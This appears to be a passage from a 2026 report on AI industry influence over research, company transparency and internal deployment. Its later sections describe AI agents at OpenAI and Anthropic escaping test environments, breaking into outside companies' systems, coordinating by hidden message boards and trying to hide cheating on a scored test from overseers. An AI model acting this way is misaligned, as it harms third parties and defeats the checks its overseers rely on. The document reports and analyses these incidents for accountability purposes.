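OpenAI is a partial exception because a charitable foundation controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can demand information about the foundation, learn in advance of changes to its rights and take it to court. State voters elect them, so OpenAI's investors cannot vote them out, and they don't own shares in the company. But neither attorney general has ever had to decide in public whether a model was too dangerous to release, and their staff are mostly lawyers. No attorney general has the same authority over Anthropic, SpaceX or Google, because no charity controls those companies.

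## Does company money change what researchers study and publish?

Attorneys general, like most directors, judges and legislators, have to rely on outside experts to tell them whether a model is dangerous. Many of those experts take money from AI companies or do their research on the companies' systems. This could change which questions they study, which results they publish, whose work other researchers cite, and who can work without a company's permission.

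### Which questions researchers choose

A sponsor can influence a field by paying for some topics and not others, without asking anyone to change a result. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) notes that industry funding pushes scientists towards applied work. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) reports that industry-funded academics publish more and can study more novel topics. Both papers rely on a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby that wasn't about AI. *The De-democratization of AI* acknowledged that there was not yet any concrete evidence of how companies' growing presence would affect AI research.

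Gnewuch and Ruas sorted about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders named in their acknowledgements. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to ten fields, compared with 75% in papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% in papers with none. The gap is small, and the ten fields appear to be the ones that company-funded papers cited most. Selecting fields that way would produce some gap automatically. Companies may also have chosen to fund researchers who already worked on topics the companies liked.

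Company funding is more concerning when researchers study the companies themselves. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare such ties to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The comparison gives a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that any particular AI paper is wrong. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that conflicts of interest often influence people subconsciously, and that people find justifications afterwards. For example, a researcher who hopes for another grant may come to find awkward questions less interesting.

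### Whose work gets cited

Company-funded papers attract more citations than others, although the best-known figures from Gnewuch and Ruas exaggerate the difference.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers, 2018–2022 | h5-index | Share called highly cited | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

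An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from a five-year period each have at least 570 citations. The shares in the fourth column match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The measure also favours small groups. If a group doubled in size with no change in how often its papers were cited, its h5-index would less than double, so its share of "highly cited" papers would fall. The medians are a fairer comparison, and the median company-funded paper still has about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one.

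This is evidence of influence, but citations can't show bias. Researchers cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, a library for building AI models, because they use the library. Companies may also fund strong groups whose work would have attracted attention anyway. Finding bias would require comparing the conclusions of company-funded and independent papers on the same question. Funding type also explains less than 2% of the variation in citations, based on the correlation of 0.133 that Gnewuch and Ruas report. They put the share at 13.3%, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation.

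Their claim that company-funded research is insular needs a similar correction. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own groups even more strongly.

The 10% of papers that acknowledged company funding is a minimum, because some of the others probably had company support too. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and many don't think of free computing time or early access to a model as funding. A company employee who writes a paper on salary may have no grant to acknowledge. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts conflicts of interest, a broader category, and finds them in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing. It takes no position on whether those conflicts did harm.

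Missing disclosures matter more when a paper advises governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 article that proposed how governments should use scientific evidence in AI policy. Five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had company affiliations that it did not disclose. Their advice may have been sound, but a legislator who read the article could not have learned from it that some of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect.

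### What medicine shows about sponsored results

The best evidence that sponsorship is linked to more favourable conclusions comes from medicine, where most trial reports name the funder and many trials address the same kind of question. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored trials were about 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent trials reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 sponsored trials would.

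More recent work also links industry funding to favourable results. *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis* cites a review of 100 orthopaedic trials in which about 85% of the industry-funded trials had favourable results, a significantly higher share than among the rest. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked only at trials with some company funding. Of the trials funded entirely by companies, 92% favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders.

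Sponsors could produce these gaps without distorting anything if they paid for large trials only when they expected success. They could also choose a weak treatment for comparison or leave a bad result unpublished, and either would mislead doctors. These causes can't be distinguished from the averages alone.

The medical evidence applies only loosely to AI. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about the effects of sponsorship on basic science than on clinical trials, and a lot of AI research looks more like basic science. A typical AI paper introduces a method and reports that it beats an older one, regardless of who funded the work. AI also has no general equivalent of the registers in which medical researchers record a trial before it starts, so unpublished studies are harder to notice.

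A safety test of a particular model is the closest thing in AI to a drug trial. Comparing company-funded and independent tests of the same models would show far more about bias than citation counts can. This would be hard to do well, because even independent testers often need the company's permission to access the model.

### What companies hold back and what they rush out

Evidence about suppressed AI results comes mostly from current and former employees. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to persuade more colleagues before publishing. The main reason was competition. Google had published the 2017 paper behind today's language models, and rivals, including OpenAI, had built products on it. Google said its teams could still publish under the changes. Some staff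 also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper about security flaws in ChatGPT, but a person close to DeepMind said it routinely publishes such work after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economics team. OpenAI's leaders replied that the company should build solutions as well as point out problems, and that its economic research had grown. Delaying publication to protect a method from rivals deprives outsiders of some knowledge, but holding back evidence of harm is worse because it leaves them falsely reassured.

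Security and commercial secrecy are often hard to separate, as they were when Anthropic redacted METR's 2026 report on the speed of its research. Confidentiality rules can also affect researchers who talk to outsiders without publishing anything. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on confidential information, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety or with speaking openly, but gave few details. Colleagues who can't tell what they are allowed to share may share less.

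Companies also have reasons to publish too quickly. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others. The share withdrawn is small, but it reflects only the errors found in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have started with the manuscripts a computer had checked. Public criticism from mathematicians seems to have had some effect. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described a new approach in which outside experts acted as "shepherds", organising groups to understand each result.

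OpenAI's ties to academic events have also drawn criticism. In *OpenAI Conference at KITP*, Peter Woit, who writes about physics and mathematics, describes an October 2026 conference at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics. All six organisers worked for OpenAI, five of them as visiting scientists, although one said in his introduction that the conference was not an OpenAI programme. The institute did not record the sessions on how physicists and AI companies work together, though it had recorded every discussion session at its previous ten conferences. There may have been an innocent reason, but people who weren't in the room cannot judge how openly the speakers discussed their employer.

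### Company grants for outside research

Companies also fund academics to study AI safety. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Five months later it disbanded the internal team behind the programme, which shows that a sponsor's priorities can change quickly. A company that picks its own grantees can also pass over its critics without having to turn them down. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund to which Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business contributed alongside governments and charities. Sharing the funding in this way makes it harder for one company to steer which projects are chosen.

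After the dispute with mathematicians, OpenAI used a similar arrangement. Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor* reports that it gave $5 million to a new programme that the Simons Foundation, a research charity, manages and awards. The foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI are together providing $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians understand results produced by AI. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid the same amount for computing like that behind its Navier–Stokes proof. A charity can protect grantees from pressure over individual projects, but OpenAI is also supplying the models and computing power. Researchers who build their work around these would struggle to continue if OpenAI withdrew them.

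Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after researchers there criticised the company. It isn't clear whether OpenAI was punishing its critics or leaving an event where it was no longer welcome. Either way, organisers who depend on company money have a reason to consider how the sponsor will react. Some AI companies also pay the organisations that evaluate their models, which raises a different problem because those evaluations are a check on the companies.

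### Unpublished science on a competitor's tools

A scientist who uses a company's model to write code or check a proof often has to give the model unpublished work, and the company may be trying to solve the same problem. Axios asked in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) whether AI laboratories now compete with their own customers, and in mathematics and biology they sometimes do.

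By default, OpenAI trains its models on what people type into individual accounts unless they opt out, but not on business accounts or data sent directly from customers' software, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. Many academics buy individual subscriptions, so they get the weaker protection.

Companies can also change the rules after researchers have come to rely on them. Security specialists use OpenAI's Daybreak Blue service to look for flaws in software. Individual users had to turn on a security setting that also stopped OpenAI from training on their data. In October 2026 OpenAI told them that it would start training on their Daybreak Blue sessions on 29 November anyway, partly to improve its safeguards against misuse (Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026)). Those sessions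 can contain clients' code and unfixed flaws. After protests OpenAI promised a separate way to opt out, but did not immediately explain how it would work.

### Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his own time, were studying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A famous open question was whether smooth motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. They applied a smooth outside force to the fluid, an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 15 August 2026 they had produced such a breakdown in the Euler equations, which omit viscosity. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself, also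 using a smooth force.

Buckmaster's suspicion rests on the timing and the method. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he said that almost nobody else he knew of was using this approach, and that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, pressed to have Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the drafts, did not accuse it of doing so, and called for an independent investigation.

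OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) acknowledges that the company began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that it later connected to the pair. But OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It gave different groups of agents every official version of the problem, including the two that allow an outside force, so it didn't need a tip to try that route. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The agents first solved the Euler problem without any outside force, which is a different result from the pair's. However, according to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution to the full problem used a method similar to the pair's, although Bubeck denied that they had influenced it.

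OpenAI's statements about training changed within two days. At first it said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Those two months include the August breakthrough, so the second statement answers much of the concern, but it doesn't cover earlier drafts or Alpöge's prompts. De-identifying the data wouldn't help much, because a proof is just as useful to a model without its author's name.

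Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, has made a similar complaint. He had worked on a problem in ChatGPT for months before OpenAI announced a solution to a related one in August 2026. He asked whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them. OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke replied that this had not happened, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). Thom now thinks the answer was too broad and has asked OpenAI to explain what it was based on. On 29 June he had switched off the use of his chats for training, but that did not settle what had happened to his earlier chats.

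OpenAI's own account largely supports Buckmaster's claim that news of his work led it to start, but the available evidence does not show that OpenAI used his drafts. Some mathematicians think that starting for that reason is bad enough. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* explains that mathematicians consider it bad form to hear about someone's promising early results and rush to finish first. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that if companies do this regularly, researchers will have a reason to keep their ideas secret. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, called the companies' goals and those of mathematicians “severely misaligned” in a joint letter.

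### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic

Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic said that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a repeating DNA pattern. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody has yet shown what the new system does.

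Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had given Claude a draft of his dissertation, an unpublished manuscript and other findings. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, materials that Mestre provided seem to show that he used Claude extensively in his research. He doubted that the agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly without help. The agents had also used data from a 2022 experiment that his team had analysed a year earlier. But he accepted that coincidences happen and said he couldn't be sure Anthropic had relied on his work.

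Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them, a broader denial than OpenAI's. However, Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 so that it could train on chats from users who allowed it. Outsiders would therefore want to know which models and chats the statement covers.

The company also described a search that could have worked without Mestre's data. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes of the right type and narrowed them down to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic accepted that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed credit only for noticing the repeating pattern beside it (NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*). Mestre says his team had found the pattern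 too.

Another possible source besides the chats is a patent application filed in 2023 by a company that Mestre advised. It covered enzymes he had found, and such applications normally become public after 18 months. Other specialists also knew about the systems. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but did not publish their exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the scientists directed the agents. As with OpenAI, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the unpublished work. Mestre has nevertheless begun moving his projects to other companies' models, where he will face the same problem.

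### Records and rules that could settle such disputes

In both disputes, the company could have been influenced in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that could test it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff heard about the work and chose the same problem or method | Dated internal messages and the first prompts | The company |
| Staff or agents opened the scientists' chats | Access logs for those accounts | The company |
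| Training on the chats improved the model | A search of the training data for distinctive passages | The company has the data, and the scientists have the drafts |
| The model found the result without their work | A repeat of the search with a model trained before the scientists shared their drafts | The company |

An independent investigator could examine this evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. If a thorough search of the training data found no trace of the drafts, that would be strong evidence in the company's favour. Finding them would be harder to interpret, because their presence wouldn't prove that they made a difference. A repeat run would help, but a model that succeeds once may fail the next time for reasons unrelated to the drafts.

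Scientists can protect part of their claim to a result themselves by publishing a digital fingerprint of each draft, a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. If they later release the draft, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file existed when the code was published. This would show who had the result first, but not whether anyone copied it.

Companies could help by publishing their prompts, naming the model and saying what led to the search. On 29 September, an independent group of mathematicians recommended more transparency about the models behind AI results, according to Infobae. The Leiden Declaration, drawn up by mathematicians from 15 universities, raises a related question about credit, namely how to tell a new AI proof from a reworking of existing research (University of Edinburgh).

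Contracts could prevent some disputes. Universities could buy business accounts for their researchers and insist that the company not train on anything they upload, even if it changes its terms later. They could also ask the company to keep its access logs and let an outside auditor inspect them after a complaint. Without a right to inspect, a scientist who suspects a breach still has to rely on the company's account of what happened to the data.

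## What can outsiders learn about a system kept inside a company?

Outsiders who want to judge a frontier system often don't know what to look for in the company's records, because most of what they know about the system comes from the company. To judge it, they would need to know how the company trained the model, what the model can do, how the company uses it internally, what has gone wrong, and who made the decisions.

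### What the leading developers disclosed in 2026

| Question | Disclosed in 2026 | Mostly kept private |
|---|---|---|
| How did the company train it? | Anthropic: most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations | Model size, data sources, length of training |
| What can it do? | Test results, usually at release | The material needed to repeat the tests |
| How does the company use it internally? | OpenAI: some facts about one unreleased model, after it had broken into another company's systems | What other unreleased models exist and what they can reach |
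| What has gone wrong? | OpenAI: a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic: four break-ins by its own models | Near misses |
| Who decided? | Anthropic: its directors and board committees, in its stock-market filing | Who approved a particular training run, and who objected |

Developers have become more secretive about training. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 came without training code and only four came with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

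The missing code matters less than it might seem, because few outsiders could afford to rerun the training. A good description of the training data would help more people, but even companies that publish their weights rarely give one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can run these models but can't find out exactly what data they were trained on.

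Companies are more open about what a model can do, since good results help to sell it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 developers and found that 12 had published capability tests. Only two supplied the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score might partly reflect answers the model had already seen. Only four of the 13 published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Stanford HAI found in 2026 that almost all leading developers report capability results, but few report results on tests of safety or fairness.

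The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in July 2026. No company earned an A in any category, including information sharing, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The grades partly reflect what the institute thinks companies should do. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey.

### Why the Transparency Index fell

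The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators if it discloses enough information. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and compute; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

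Because every indicator counts equally, publishing terms of use earns as much as publishing a risk test. OpenAI scored 35 out of 100, but at most three of those points came from the 34 indicators on data, compute and other resources. A developer can also earn a point by stating that it doesn't have a figure, such as the electricity a training run used, and naming the company that does, which might be its host. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer can usually earn the point by saying so. Dividing the work between developer and host can therefore leave the public with less information without lowering the developer's score.

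The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the test. They wrote 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept only nine. Many became stricter, so a vague description of a model's abilities no longer earned a point. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index, with an average score of 21.5. Only seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14, and the reports that researchers compiled scored about half as high as the companies' own. A company that writes its own report can include facts that outsiders could not have found.

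Some companies disclosed less than they had before. OpenAI named Microsoft's Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4, and Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI appear in both editions, and their average score fell from 50.5 to 35, so the newcomers don't explain the fall among the best-known developers. Part of it probably comes from the stricter questions and from Anthropic and Mistral no longer writing their own reports. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian article from October, also advises caution about the comparison because the criteria changed. It is safer to conclude that the leading companies disclose little than that they became a third less transparent in a year.

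The index has its own ties to industry. Kevin Klyman, one of its main authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. He and his colleagues disclosed this and wrote that the scores were final by then and that another author had reviewed his work.

### Which reasons for secrecy hold up

Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that rivals could copy their work, thieves could steal the model and criminals could misuse the information. Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them. For instance, it argued that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them, and that compute figures, combined with details such as model size, could help others work out its methods.

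Competition is a fair reason to keep training methods, code and the exact mix of data private, at least for a time. It is a weaker reason to hide total compute, which outsiders can often estimate. Anthropic partly disclosed its total compute in December 2026, despite expecting some disadvantage from doing so. Google's point about combining figures justifies withholding some of them, but not all. Rivals, unlike the public, can also learn from researchers they hire from one another, within the limits of confidentiality agreements.

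The risk of theft justifies keeping the weights and the details of their protection secret, but not refusing to describe that protection at all. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, gave a general description, and Wan and colleagues think doing so weakens security little, if at all.

Fear of misuse justifies withholding a working recipe for a weapon or the details of an unfixed software flaw, but it seldom justifies hiding that a danger exists. Larkfield, the fictional chemical-model company, could announce that its model had produced a recipe for a poison and keep the recipe itself private. A company can likewise publish the dates of a break-in, the number of systems affected and its staff's mistakes without giving attackers instructions.

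None of these arguments applies to information about who made a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record, before each important decision takes effect, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would get a summary that named the person responsible. An outside supervisor would see the full record, including the names of objectors, so that junior staff could object without being punished. Such a record would barely help rivals build a model.

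Legal risk may explain some of the remaining secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their data sources, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing a known risk could also help an injured customer sue. Company lawyers are reasonably concerned about this, but their concern is a poor reason for the public to accept less information.

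IBM scored 95 on the index, so near-complete disclosure is technically possible. However, IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. A company that isn't competing to build the most capable model gives up much less by being open about how it works.

### Why effects can come before release

Companies publish most of their information about a model when they release it. But a developer can begin using a model for its own work, known as internal deployment, months before release, and may never release it. During internal deployment there are no customers to complain, and outside testers see the model only if the company lets them.

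For some risks, the period before a model's release may be the most dangerous. A company's own engineers usually get its most capable model first. They may connect it to source code, research computers and passwords that customers cannot reach, and they can let it work for much longer than customers can. They may also ask it to help build the next model, and a flaw could pass from one to the other before anyone outside the company had examined either. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than serving customers, so much of what a developer does with its models happens out of public view.

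A released model reaches far more people than an internal one, and harms such as fraud or bad medical advice mostly depend on that reach. But a company could lose control of a model, or use one to speed up its research dramatically, without releasing it.

Safeguards can be weaker inside the company than in the finished product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could cut their tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. The agents in the 2026 incident had none of that protection. An outsider who tested only the finished product would have learned little about how the same model might behave inside the company.

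The Transparency Index scores each company's flagship model, so it leaves out models the public has never heard of. A sponsor with rights to internal models, as Microsoft had under its 2025 contract with OpenAI, might know more, but the published terms did not require Microsoft to tell the public.

### OpenAI's incident from May to July 2026

The clearest case began before internal deployment, while OpenAI was still training and testing its models. The agents came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, except the 17 July date of its message to Hugging Face. That date comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, as cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

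| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents start leaving one another messages and reach the internet without permission | By late May, one OpenAI team has noticed some of this |
| 4–8 July | The agents cause an outage; staff open a security incident, repair the service and resume testing | The leaders in charge don't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance |
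| 8–13 July | The agents set up a new message board and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't know about the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | The public knows about the break-in but not OpenAI's part in it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI understands what happened |
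| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | The public |

OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first observation to understand what its agents had done, and told the public one day later. The delay was mainly an internal failure. One team had part of the information, but the people handling the July outage did not. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company believes the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

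According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison drew on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference on 5 August. In its written account, OpenAI emphasises its own investigation, which had already found the agents' activity. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that neither company could easily have worked out the whole story alone.

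Outsiders learned the details gradually. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that a second company, Modal Labs, said an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis. Their investigators found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, not one or two as people had previously believed, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

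The outside investigators also corrected press reports that the break-in was an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could hide their cheating. That makes the incident more worrying, because people rely on such scores and records to find out what a model has done.

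OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in, but not May and June, when a team noticed the agents' behaviour without the company recognising its importance. For that earlier period, outsiders depend largely on what OpenAI has chosen to tell them. OpenAI's summary refers to "an internal team" and "leaders" without naming anyone. Its technical report omits the agents' exact instructions, so outsiders can't judge how far those instructions contributed.

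OpenAI changed who can stop the work. For the most serious alerts, it now expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. These are substantial steps, but outsiders would need to see later alerts and how staff responded to them to know whether the new rule is being followed.

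### What the UN-mandated panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

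The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. That seems right, because a single incident can show that something is possible but not how often to expect it.

Even this panel had to work largely from material that the companies had released. Its page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel also points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. If each developer keeps its near misses private, the others may have to discover the same problem themselves.

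### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, a count that later rose to four. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from an outside company's testing environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

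Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. Outsiders can infer little about the danger from this rate, because one break-in can do great damage and most of the tests may have given the models no opportunity to attempt one. They can learn more from the search. Anthropic already had the records, but it apparently didn't know what they contained until a competitor's trouble gave it a reason to look. The count later rose by one, so the first search may have missed an incident.

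Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing results that embarrassed it. But when another company has reported no such incidents, outsiders can't tell whether there were none or nobody looked. Public databases don't solve this. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its editors work from journalism and other submitted reports, so they can't count incidents that a company has kept private or failed to notice.

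### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees know things that a company has not published, but they may lose a lot of money if they talk about them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and it could cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Those who signed were also barred from revealing that the promise existed. Vox exposed the practice that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

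Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. OpenAI then dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises. Nobody knows how many warnings the agreements prevented. Employees must still keep company secrets. Several laws now protect staff who report certain dangers, but those laws don't cover everything an outsider might want to know.

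Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 got far more attention. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had moved to safety work a week before he left. He accused both companies of “gambling with our lives” in a race to build AI that improves itself. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he left two months before he was due to receive shares, which makes it harder to argue that he spoke out for money.

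Coxon mostly told the public what people inside the companies believe. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said executives and senior researchers privately fear AI could kill everyone. By his account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them but felt it had to race less careful rivals. These are one person's impressions, and the coverage of his posts describes no new test result or hidden incident that an outsider could check.

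His colleagues' replies made Coxon's warning more credible. Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. Such different estimates from well-informed people suggest that inside knowledge doesn't settle how large the risk is. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan is useful evidence, because he was in a good position to know and had little to gain by saying so.

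In an opinion article for the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to depend on employees to learn that something may be going wrong. Resignations are an unreliable source because each depends on one person's conscience, savings and willingness to face publicity, and staff can report only the dangers they recognise.

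## How independent are evaluators who work with the company's permission?

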